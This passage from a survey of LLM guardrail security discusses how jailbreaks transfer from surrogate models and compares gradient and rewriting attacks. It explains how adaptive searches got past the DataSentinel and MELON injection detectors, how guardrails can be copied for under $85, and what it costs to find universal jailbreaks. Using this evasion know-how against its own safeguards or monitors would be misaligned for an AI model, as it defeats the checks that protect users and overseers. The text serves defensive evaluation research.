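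To compare two models, they gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represented most similarly in its activations and drew a link to each. If $G$ and $G'$ are the sets of links for the two models, their similarity is

$$m = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}.$$

A value of 0.42 means that 42% of the links found in either model appear in both.

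Across all 380 ordered pairs of models, an attack's strength on the surrogate predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. The prediction was sometimes good and sometimes poor for dissimilar pairs, but never poor for highly similar ones. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues made some surrogates more similar to their targets and measured transfer again. They trained each surrogate to imitate its target's replies to about 52,000 harmless requests. The similarity between Qwen2.5 14B and Gemma 2 27B, for example, rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Transfer improved for all three pairs they tried, both for existing jailbreaks and for new ones developed on the retrained surrogate.

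The researchers never sent the target a harmful request during this training, so a provider looking for such requests would have seen nothing wrong, though it might have noticed the volume. The same mechanism may explain the 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, because Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations users had shared from ChatGPT. Angell and colleagues used only open models without filters as targets, so the experiment doesn't establish how much imitation would help against a commercial service. They also warn that weak automated judges count harmless answers as successes and so overstate transfer.

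Angell and colleagues conclude that companies need safeguards outside the model, such as separate classifiers, because a model trained to refuse is still exposed to attacks developed on similar models. Attackers can also copy classifiers. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025), copies of three commercial guardrails, trained only by querying the originals, had 80% to 87% accuracy on a type of attack missing from their training data.

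McKenzie and colleagues recommend making the filter harder to imitate. A company can train the filter on private data or start from an unpublished model, and can avoid releasing closely related models or offering them through a public moderation service. Publishing a related model helps other developers protect their products, but it also gives attackers a good surrogate for the filter.

### Gradient attacks on text

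A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so a guardrail that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack. But a guardrail that has passed a gradient-based test still needs black-box tests, because a gradient search is only one white-box attack and may miss prompts that a black-box method finds easily.

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared three attacks on 200 harmful requests, with up to ten steps per request. The first was a gradient search, the second used a language model to rewrite the prompt after each reply, and the third applied ready-made templates at random. The table gives the attack success rates.

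| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 36% | 98% | 86% |
| Qwen3 4B with extra safety training | 67% | 75% | 83% |

Anyone with Qwen3 4B's weights could use the rewriting method instead of the gradient search, so the true white-box success rate is at least 98%, apart from errors by the judge. The gradient search alone would suggest that the model resists most white-box attackers. Judging errors may be common here, since a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged every attempt, but they are unlikely to explain a gap of 62 percentage points between two attacks scored by the same judge.

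Whether the extra safety training helps also depends on the attack. It cut the success rate of rewriting from 98% to 75% but raised that of the gradient search from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the training covered attacks in natural language but not the odd strings that gradient searches produce.

This gradient search was much shorter than usual. Nasr and colleagues describe a standard version that takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens. Ehghaghi and colleagues allowed ten steps of 128 candidates each, or 1,280 candidates, about 0.5% as many, so the 36% partly reflects how short the search was.

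Gradient searches need many queries because text is discrete. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of replacing one token with another, so the search has to test many replacements to find one that works. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens there are about $10^{89}$ strings of 20 tokens, and a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the reply. In image research, a gradient attack that did worse than a black-box one was a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. With text, a gradient attack can do worse than a black-box one even on a model with no added guardrail, as happened with Qwen3 4B.

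Nasr and colleagues call current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. A failed gradient attack is therefore weak evidence that a guardrail works, especially if the testers have not shown that the same search succeeds without the guardrail. Successful gradient attacks are still informative. Against RPO, the optimized defensive prompt in the re-test, a gradient search succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%.

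## Whether the attacker knows how the guardrail works

An attacker's knowledge of how a guardrail works affects which attacks they try. This knowledge is separate from their access, meaning what they can see of the guardrail during an attack, which affects how well they can measure their progress.

The 2017 study of image detectors distinguished attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge. The table applies these levels to the example assistant and gives a test that roughly matches each one.

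| Level | What the attacker knows about the filters | A test at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing, not even that they exist | AgentDojo's static attacks |
| Limited | Their type and how the company trained them | The 2025 reinforcement-learning attacks, in which the attacking model read each guardrail's methods section |
| Perfect | Everything, including parameters and thresholds | The white-box attacks on eight injection guardrails |

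Perfect knowledge, as Carlini and Wagner define it, includes the detector's parameters, so it also requires a high level of access. But some guardrails, such as defensive prompts, have no parameters of their own. Anyone who obtains the text of a defensive prompt knows everything about that guardrail, even if the model behind it is closed.

An attacker who starts with no knowledge of how a filter works may still discover what it lets through by running a search that revises its attempts after each reply.

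### When a guardrail may depend on a secret

Kerckhoffs's principle allows the defender to keep a key secret. Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for such a secret. The defender must be able to generate a new one efficiently after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must learn nothing about it.

Their example of a bad secret is a fixed random vector that a defender adds to every output of a classifier. An attacker who can work out the normal output can recover the vector by subtracting that output from the one they see. Randomness that the defender generates separately for each input is acceptable, as long as the attacker is allowed to know its distribution.

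A fresh random key meets both conditions. There are $26^7$, or about 8 billion, strings of seven capital letters, so an attacker has almost no chance of guessing the key. If the guardrail draws a new key for every request, a leaked key won't work on later requests.

Attackers can extract a hidden system prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used list of security risks, advises developers not to treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Even if the exact wording never leaks, attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by sending messages and watching the replies. Developers can easily change the wording, but the new prompt will usually contain much the same rules. According to the security company Akamai, the 2026 edition of the list expands the leakage entry into a category called "Hidden Context Exposure".

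An undisclosed filter meets neither condition well. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, researchers copied commercial filters for less than $85 in API fees. Retraining a small filter can also be cheap, but a new filter of the same type, trained on similar data, may have many of the same weaknesses. In the 2017 study, attacks developed on a separately trained copy of a detector usually worked on the original.

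Some guardrails give the agent a fixed dummy task and check how it behaves. The defender can replace the task by writing a new sentence. It is harder to rule out that an attacker will extract the task, because only a limited number of tasks are suitable and the attacker can prepare for the likely ones.

These conditions determine whether a secret is reasonable to keep. They don't guarantee that the attacker needs it.

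### DataSentinel and the hidden key

DataSentinel, one of the twelve guardrails in the 2025 re-test, screens outside text for injections before the main model reads it. A separate detection model receives an instruction to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, and then the outside text. If the text contains an injection, the detection model is likely to follow it and forget the key. Let $g$ be the detection model, $s_k$ the instruction containing key $k$, and $x$ the outside text. DataSentinel flags $x$ if

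$$k \notin g(s_k \,\|\, x),$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of text.

This works best if the detection model is easy to hijack, so the developers trained it to be more vulnerable to injections. Leaving out averages over tasks, the training solves

$$\min_g \Big[\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell(k,\, g(s_k \| x_c)) - \alpha\,\ell(y_e,\, f(s_t \| x_c))\big) + \beta\,\ell(k,\, g(s_k \| x))\Big].$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when a model is likely to produce the desired text. The inner maximum represents an attacker who seeks a contaminated text $x_c$ that makes the detection model repeat the key and makes the main model $f$, which is following the user's instruction $s_t$, produce the attacker's output $y_e$. The outer minimum trains the detection model to repeat the key on clean texts but not on contaminated ones. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the terms. As in adversarial training for images,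 the detection model trains against attacks on its current version.

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows the parameters of both models and the instruction template, but not the key. This assumption closely follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The paper compares the key to a cryptographic one, but it also prints the default key used in its experiments, so a company that kept the default would have no secret key.

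Across nine existing attacks and seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarization, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of contaminated texts and flagged almost no clean ones. It also missed at most 6% under three adaptive attacks, except when the user's task and the attacker's were both sentiment analysis, where it missed 87%. In that case, the attacker can change the answer with misleading data alone, so there may be no injected instruction for the detection model to follow.

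In the re-test, the main model had to do either sentiment analysis or spam detection, and the attacker tried to make it do the other. DataSentinel failed in every case. The hijacked model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no guardrail. The two tasks were different, so the exception the developers had reported doesn't explain these failures.

Differences between the attacks probably explain the different results. The developers' automated attack was a 50-step gradient search, and such searches are unreliable on text. The reinforcement-learning attack made almost no progress early on, so a tester who stopped then would have reported a strong guardrail. It later found a few attempts that partly worked and improved them quickly.

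The attacking model's score depended partly on how likely the detection model was to repeat the real key. Nasr and colleagues therefore used information derived from that key, which an attacker does not have under the original threat model. This probably made little difference, because an attacker with the detection model's parameters can calculate a similar score with invented keys, as the developers did in their own adaptive attack.

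In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) reduced detection by guardrails of this type to as little as 1.5% without access to parameters. They attribute the weakness to the key and the attacker's text sharing one prompt. Neither group had to guess the key, so a longer key or one that changed more often would not have helped.

### MELON and the second run

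MELON protects agents that use tools, such as email or a calendar. When an injection succeeds, the agent's next action depends much more on the injected text than on the user's request. MELON therefore runs the agent a second time with the same outside material but replaces the user's request with a neutral task, such as summarizing the content. If both runs try the same action, such as emailing the same stranger, the instruction probably came from the outside material.

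MELON compares tool calls, the agent's requests to use a tool. Let $C$ be the calls that the agent is about to make in the normal run and $H$ all the calls from the second run so far. MELON stops the agent if

$$\max_{c \in C,\; h \in H} \mathrm{sim}(c, h) > \theta,$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity of meaning and the threshold $\theta$ is 0.8. It keeps earlier calls in $H$ because the two runs may reach the injected instruction at different steps.

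In *MELON*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested their guardrail on 629 AgentDojo cases with four fixed attack templates. The average attack success rate fell from 16.1% to 0.24% on GPT-4o and from 28.5% to 1.27% on Llama 3.3 70B. The guardrail roughly doubled the cost of running the agent and reduced the share of ordinary tasks GPT-4o completed from 80% to 68%.

The developers also offer a mathematical guarantee for a version with $n$ different dummy tasks, which averages the similarity over all of them. If the average for attacks is expected to be $\mu$, and $\mu > \theta$, the probability of missing an attack is at most

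$$e^{-2n(\mu-\theta)^2}.$$

With 100 dummy tasks, $\mu = 0.7$ and $\theta = 0.5$, the bound on the chance of missing an attack is about 0.03%. But an adaptive attacker tries to lower $\mu$. If $\mu$ falls to 0.3, the same inequality shows that the guardrail catches the attack at most 0.03% of the time. SmoothLLM's vote had the same problem.

The re-test ran the evolutionary search against MELON twice on Llama 3.3 70B, once without any information about the guardrail and once with full knowledge of the paper and code.

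| Attack on Llama 3.3 70B | No guardrail | MELON |
|---|---|---|
| Static attack | 35% | 23% |
| Search without knowledge of MELON | 100% | 76% |
| Search with full knowledge of MELON | – | 95% |

Nasr and colleagues explain that the uninformed search found, by chance, injections that took effect only in the normal run. The informed search found a way to produce such injections deliberately.

### What secrecy added in this comparison

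The MELON guardrail stopped 24% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it but only 5% when the attacker knew everything, so secrecy accounted for 19 of the 24 percentage points of protection in this test. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes the attacker knows how the system works, a developer could claim only the 5%.

With 80 cases in each version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 30 points, even if there were no other source of error. The search's results also vary considerably between runs, which makes the range wider.

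The set-up may also have made MELON perform unusually badly. In the re-test, 23% of static attacks got past it on Llama, whereas its developers had measured less than 3% for each of their four templates on the same model. The re-test used a smaller set of cases and may have configured the agent differently. On Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, no static attacks succeeded against MELON, but the search still succeeded in 89% and 71% of cases, respectively.

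The comparison also doesn't show which knowledge helped the informed attacker, who learned that MELON existed, how it compared the two runs and which dummy task it used. If knowing the dummy task helped most, a company could recover some protection by choosing its own task and changing it regularly. Zhu and colleagues tried four alternatives, including translation and grammar checking, and the success rate of their strongest attack template on GPT-4o stayed between 0.95% and 1.43%. Changing the task therefore does little to weaken the defence, but nobody has shown that it stops an informed attacker.

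Keeping the guardrail secret might help much more against attackers who get less feedback. The uninformed search could make up to 800 attempts per case and read the agent's output after each one, whereas an attacker who can plant only a single injection can't learn by trial and error. MELON's threat model gives the attacker no view of the agent's inputs or outputs, so the re-test doesn't strictly refute the original claim, but it does represent an attacker who can practise on their own account with the same product.

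There is no similar measurement for DataSentinel, because the attacking model had DataSentinel's methods section throughout. The 19 points therefore come from one guardrail, one model and one search method, and are not a general estimate of how much secrecy helps a guardrail.

### How details become known

Companies disclose some of how their guardrails work. Anthropic's May 2025 report on its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 describes classifiers that monitor both inputs and outputs. Anthropic has also disclosed that it uses more powerful classifiers offline to look for jailbreaks, and that some users have access to models without the real-time output restrictions. Anyone who reads these documents knows that the classifiers exist and roughly what they do.

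An attacker can often guess roughly how a new injection filter works, because developers tend to use similar methods. For example, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are all small language models trained on a mixture of harmless prompts and known attacks. They differ slightly in size and training data.

People can also learn about a guardrail by using the product. Refusal messages and response times can show which component blocked a request. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that outsiders could sometimes identify which open-source guardrail an application uses. Employees and contractors also know the details, and some later work elsewhere.

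Defenders should therefore expect a determined attacker to know a guardrail's type, its position in the system and its general training method. They can reasonably hope to keep exact thresholds, private training data and recent changes secret for a while. If the guardrail uses a random key, that is the only one of its secrets they can replace instantly.

### Whether to publish the details

Withholding details about a guardrail takes a company little effort and can slow attackers down. An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works has to make more attempts to find out, which gives the company more chances to notice. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since a company can test against fully informed attackers without publishing anything.

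Anthropic's work with government testers suggests that details of how a guardrail works are valuable to testers, and the same details would help criminals. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave American and British government teams its safeguard architecture, a list of known vulnerabilities, its detailed content rules and live classifier scores. The company also supplied versions of the models without safeguards. According to the company, the documents let testers concentrate on promising areas instead of "searching blindly for weaknesses".

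The main objection to secrecy is that it also keeps out independent testers. Researchers can't design a proper adaptive attack on a guardrail they know nothing about, so they may report a low attack success rate that reflects their ignorance. Well-funded attackers can spend months working out how the guardrail behaves, while an academic team may have a small budget and must follow the provider's terms of use. The public must then rely on the provider's own claims.

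Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell human testers about every defense in the system. They did not do this in their own competition, but contestants still produced 69 successful injections against MELON. They also recommend that academic developers release their code and make the guardrail easy for others to attack by hand.

Publication also helps other defenders. Zhu and colleagues analyzed 66 attacks that MELON had missed and found that 73% achieved their goal through the agent's reply to the user, which MELON does not check. A company can use this finding to decide whether it also needs an output filter, although attackers can read it too. Anthropic planned to share its method for detecting dangerous conversations about nuclear technology with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could build similar classifiers.

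Sharing details only with vetted testers avoids some of the risk. The government teams found several serious weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, including a universal jailbreak that led the company to restructure its safeguards. But Anthropic gives no comparison with testers who lacked the documents, so it is unclear how many of these weaknesses the government teams would have found without them. The company also chose what to publish about the results, and it did not report how often attacks succeed against the current version.

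The case for secrecy is strongest for keys and for weaknesses the company has not yet fixed, because disclosing them immediately helps attackers. It is weaker for the general mechanism, which attackers can often infer and which outside researchers need to know to test the guardrail properly.

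## How many attempts the attacker gets, and what they cost

An attacker who doesn't know how a filter works can often make up for it with more attempts. The search that used no knowledge of MELON usually got past it, but might have failed with ten attempts instead of 800. A guardrail's measured strength therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, which depends on what each one costs.

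### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

The earlier example of 230 attempts assumed that each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability $p$. All of $k$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so the chance of at least one success is

$$S(k) = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $p$ of 0.1% of succeeding, the attacker succeeds 9.5% of the time with 100 attempts and 63% of the time with 1,000. Doubling the number of attempts $k$ roughly doubles the attack success rate as long as $kp$ is small.

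Real requests differ in how likely each attempt is to succeed. Suppose half of the requests can never succeed and the other half succeed 0.2% of the time per attempt. A test with one attempt per request would again give a success rate of 0.1%. With 100 attempts per request, the rate is 9.1%, close to the 9.5% from before. With 1,000 attempts it is 43%, and it can't exceed 50% however many attempts the attacker makes.

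In general, let $p_i$ be the chance of success per attempt on request $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over $n$ requests. Then

$$S(k) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big], \qquad \bar p \;\le\; S(k) \;\le\; 1-(1-\bar p)^k.$$

If 0.1% of requests get past a guardrail in one attempt, anywhere from 0.1% to 63% could get past it within 1,000 attempts, so testers have to make the attempts to find the actual figure. It would be 63% if every request had the same chance of succeeding on each attempt, and 0.1% if each request either always succeeded or never did.

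Luo and Han's repeated-request baseline shows how large the gap can be. Its success rate was 23% at five tries and 37% at 80. If each try had had the same chance of success for every request and model, the rate at 80 would have been more than 98%.

An attacker who learns from each reply can also exceed the upper limit, because later attempts are better than earlier ones, as in the reinforcement-learning attack on DataSentinel. Someone who sends 100 slight variations of one prompt is less likely to succeed than the formula predicts, because whatever stops the first will probably stop the rest.

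### Attempt counts in system cards

The *System Card* that Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026 describes the company's tests of the model and gives success rates for prompt injections after one, ten and fifteen attempts. The rates come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public attack competitions. Gray Swan took 1,804 attacks that had transferred well between models and ran them in 37 scenarios involving coding, tools and computer use. The last column below applies the formula for equally exposed requests to the one-attempt rate.

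| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Rounding makes the formula almost useless for Fable 5.1. A published rate of 0.1% could be anything from 0.05% to 0.15%, so the formula gives between 0.7% and 2.2% after fifteen attempts. This range widens as the number of attempts grows. *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on the card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, lists rates of about 0.1% at one attempt and 4.8% or 6.1% at 100, depending on whether the model used extended thinking. For 100 attempts, the formula gives 9.5% if the true single-attempt rate is 0.1% and 4.9% if it is 0.05%.

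The most resistant model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an attack success rate of 9.2% after fifteen attempts, and most others had rates between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan used a static set of attacks and did not adapt them to the models in the comparison.

Anthropic also reports a coding test with 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the automated attacker, Shade, on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models, and ran it unchanged against the new ones. The table compares results with and without Anthropic's probes, which look for injected instructions in what an agent's tools return. All three models had thinking turned on.

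| Model | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken, by formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | 9.26% | 31 | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 2.05% | 18 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 2.68% | 27 | 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.39% | 11 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 0.3% | 7 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 0.09% | 5 | 7 |

If Shade's successes against Fable 5.1 had been spread evenly across the 40 scenarios, each scenario would have had about a four-in-a-billion chance of surviving 200 attempts. Nine survived, so the successes must have been concentrated in the weaker scenarios. The nine that survived may still be vulnerable to an attacker with different methods.

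The differences between systems look larger when measured by the share of attempts that succeed than by the number of scenarios broken. The probes cut Fable 5.1's share of successful attempts by 78% but its number of broken scenarios by only 42%. An attacker with a single attempt would be more than three times as likely to succeed against Fable 5.1 as against Opus 5, but one with 200 attempts would break 31 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and 27 on Opus 5.

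Anthropic calls this threat model deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. The argument is reasonable for an agent that a company uses internally, but less convincing for a public product, where attackers can practise on their own accounts.

Higher attempt counts matter most when a model is moderately vulnerable. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported that attacks in a computer-use test without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%. The single-attempt rate alone greatly understates the risk from a persistent attacker. Applying the formula to that rate overstates the risk, because eight independent attempts with a 17.8% chance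 each would already bring the success rate to 79%.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. Other developers have disclosed less about repeated attempts. In June 2026, VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card gave a single score for injections, based on known attacks, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

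Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models from both companies, but its main jailbreak figure is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For requests about biological weapons, this was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4% and 5.7%. By the inequality above, Astra's 2.9% is compatible with any rate from 2.9% to 95% after 100 attempts, so Astra could be the easier model to break for an attacker who keeps trying.

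Success also varies between attackers. In Gray Swan's competition figures, 2.8% of 5.7 million messages broke a model. Participants sent more than 1,200 messages each on average, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 ever succeeded. Many of the others may have given up early, and the successful ones were probably more skilled or persistent. The 2.8% therefore doesn't describe a typical person's chance per message.

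### Measuring attempts by computation

Counting attempts doesn't account for how much computation each one takes. A ready-made template needs one reply from the target model, while a single step of a gradient search can take more than a hundred runs of the model. Ehghaghi and colleagues therefore measure an attack's computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are basic arithmetic steps. A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2NL$ operations to process $L$ tokens, and computing a gradient takes about $4NL$ more.

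For each budget of $\lambda$ steps, they record the risk $R(\lambda)$, which is the share of harmful requests that the attack has broken so far, and the average computation per request, $\bar C(\lambda)$. The attack stops working on a request once it succeeds. Plotting risk against computation as the budget grows gives a risk-compute curve. To compare curves, the researchers use the compute to 50% risk,

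$$C_{50} = \min_{\lambda}\big\{\bar C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\big\},$$

which is infinite if the attack never breaks half of the requests within the budget, here ten steps.

The table gives this measure, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs), for Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers also released the versions from earlier stages of training. The three attacks are those Ehghaghi and colleagues ran on the Qwen models.

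| Version of Tulu 3 8B | Templates | Rewriting | Gradient search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction training | 9.2 | 11.2 | 59.3 |
| After training on example answers | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached |
| After training on preferred answers | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 |
| Final | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 |

On the final model, gradient search needed about 20 times as much computation as templates to reach 50% risk. It succeeded on 54% of requests within ten steps, compared with 90% for templates, so an attacker would have no reason to prefer it. The final model also took less computation to break than the version two stages earlier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the later training overfitted to data with few attacks and gave too little weight to refusals.

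Attacks with the same infinite value can still differ. Neither rewriting nor gradient search succeeded on half of the requests against the second version, but rewriting raised risk about seven times as much per operation. An average over requests can also obscure differences between categories. On the Qwen3 4B model with extra safety training, templates needed roughly five times as much computation to reach 50% risk for harassment as for cybercrime.

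The compute needed to reach 50% risk depends partly on the size of the target model. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, this compute rose 20-fold for gradient search. But each pass through the larger model takes about 15 times as much computation, so the attacker needed only about a third more passes. The distinction between compute and number of passes matters for hosted models, where the company runs the hardware and attackers pay by the token.

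The reported compute totals may be too low. The researchers' formula includes the judge that checks each reply, an 8-billion-parameter model that processes around 2,000 tokens per check. One check should take about 32 TFLOPs, which is more than the 25.7 reported for the whole template attack. Adding the missing compute to every attack would narrow the gap between them, although gradient search would probably still use the most.

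None of these amounts of computation would deter an attacker. The gradient searches took three to ten hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. The measure is more useful for comparing attacks and models than for judging whether someone has the resources to carry out an attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues also did not test attacks designed for a particular guardrail, which might need less computation.

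### The price of a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organization, measures the attacker's effort in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend on a commercial model to find a universal jailbreak.

The attacks combined building blocks from a set of 67, mostly techniques adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The set allows more than 100 million valid combinations, and a program drew 1,000 at random. It tested them on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The program first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. Combinations that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests, and those that passed the same threshold again went on to the full set of 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak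 if it worked on at least 75% of a domain's 72 requests.

An experienced attacker on the team also chose 500 combinations by hand. The table gives the results for July 2026.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
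| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

The expert helped more than the raw counts show, because there were half as many expert combinations. The share that worked rose from 6.3% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from 1.8% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro when the expert chose the combinations. The expert did not tune them to either model and had to spread them evenly over the main attack strategies, so an attacker free to concentrate on one model could probably do better.

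The $58 is what FAR.AI spent on the random search against Grok 4.5, divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. A real attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for someone who tests combinations in random order and stops at the first that works. This attacker screens each combination on eight requests and confirms the promising ones on a total of 103, enough to be fairly sure that the success rate is really above 75%. The expected cost is

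$$c \times \big[8 + s\,(103-8)\big] \times m \times D.$$

Here $c$ is the price of one request, $s$ the share of combinations that pass the screening, and $m$ the average number of combinations the attacker goes through to find one that works. The factor $D$, which is at least 1, raises the estimate if the successful combinations are variations on the same idea. For example, at five cents per request, with a 10% pass rate, 50 combinations per success and $D = 2$, the attacker would spend about $88.

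The price depends heavily on which attacker FAR.AI assumes. For cyber requests on Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, an attacker who screens first pays $206, and one who runs the full test on every combination pays $954. The models rank in the same order under all three methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar amounts.

For the two models that resisted every combination tested, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak has only a lower bound. If more than about 0.3% of the possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of 1,000 would have included one at least 95% of the time. Timm and colleagues convert this limit into a minimum price of about $14,200. They give the same figure for every model and domain where no combination succeeded, including Grok 4.5 on biology. The figure depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tested, so it can't show which of the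 two models is harder to break.

The automated judges probably missed some jailbreaks. When FAR.AI staff checked 600 replies by hand, they found that the judges had missed 24% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. The organization's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), wrongly describes the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working in every domain. The random search found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and most of the ones it did find worked in only one domain.

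FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the leaderboard. Under version 1.0, developers should ensure that no known or easily found attack of the types tested can reliably get operational help with these weapons or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues set this level because some companies already meet it with publicly described methods, so a model that fails is less secure than it could be. Models that meet the standard may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

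The most important omission is attacks that use the target's replies to improve. Timm and colleagues left them out because running them across so many combinations would cost too much, but they note that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. The $14,200 is therefore a lower bound for random search only, and an adaptive search might cost less. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a February 2026 report by the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated search that found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's classifiers with 660,000 queries, costing about $330, and for OpenAI's GPT-5 input filter with 800,000 queries, costing about $210. Those costs exclude months of research, and the search used accounts exempt from bans.

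Companies have released newer models since the July test, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, so these prices don't cover the current flagship models. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out. A new model version can be safer in some domains and less safe in others. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert combinations that worked as universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten to zero, but the numbers in the other four domains stayed about the same or rose.

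### Rate limits and closed accounts

When each query costs a fraction of a cent, the provider's rules can restrict an attacker more than the price does. The simplest rule is a rate limit. If an account can send 1,000 requests a day, a search that needs 660,000 takes nearly two years on one account but less than a week on 100. The limit only delays the search, and the delay helps most if the provider changes its filters in the meantime. Rate limits do little against short attacks. The evolutionary search often broke MetaSecAlign within a few dozen attempts, which an ordinary user might make in an afternoon.

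Closing accounts limits the total number of attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and each failure leads the provider to close the account with probability $b$. The chance of succeeding before the account closes is

$$q = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}.$$

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ = 0.1% and each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account closed, the attacker succeeds on 9% of accounts and needs 11 accounts on average. If the chance of closure is 10%, the average rises to about 100 accounts. The accounts may then be the attacker's main expense. They are cheap if opening one takes only an email address, and more expensive if the provider checks phone numbers, payment cards or identity documents.

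This calculation assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts. An adaptive attacker learns from earlier replies and can use that knowledge to continue the search on a new account, unless the provider links the accounts.

Providers can't close an account after a single flag, because filters also flag harmless messages. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a customer who sends 100 harmless messages has a 63% chance of at least one flag. The provider has to tolerate several flags before acting, so an attacker can also be flagged several times before losing the account.

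FAR.AI's prices don't include the cost of lost accounts. In the random search, about one combination in 16 was a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 and one in 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first round used 40 requests per combination, so someone repeating it would need an average of about 640 requests to find a working combination for Grok, or 2,200 for Gemini. All of these requests would be about weapons or cyberattacks, so a provider that closes accounts for such requests could make the search much more expensive.

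None of these rules limits practice on an open surrogate model or attacks on an open target, because the developer cannot count attempts or close accounts.

Limits on accounts also work poorly against injections, because an attacker who doesn't care which user is hijacked gets one attempt per recipient. Anthropic's card points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If the injection works on one agent in a thousand, the attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one, even though each agent reads only one malicious message.

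### What a dollar figure leaves out

Tools and skill can cost more than the queries. FAR.AI calculated its prices for an attacker who already has its toolkit, so for anyone else they show only how hard each model is to break relative to the others. To build the toolkit, people had to collect the attacks, write code to combine them and prepare test requests. A day of an expert's time may cost more than the $58 or even the $278, though it could also save the attacker many queries.

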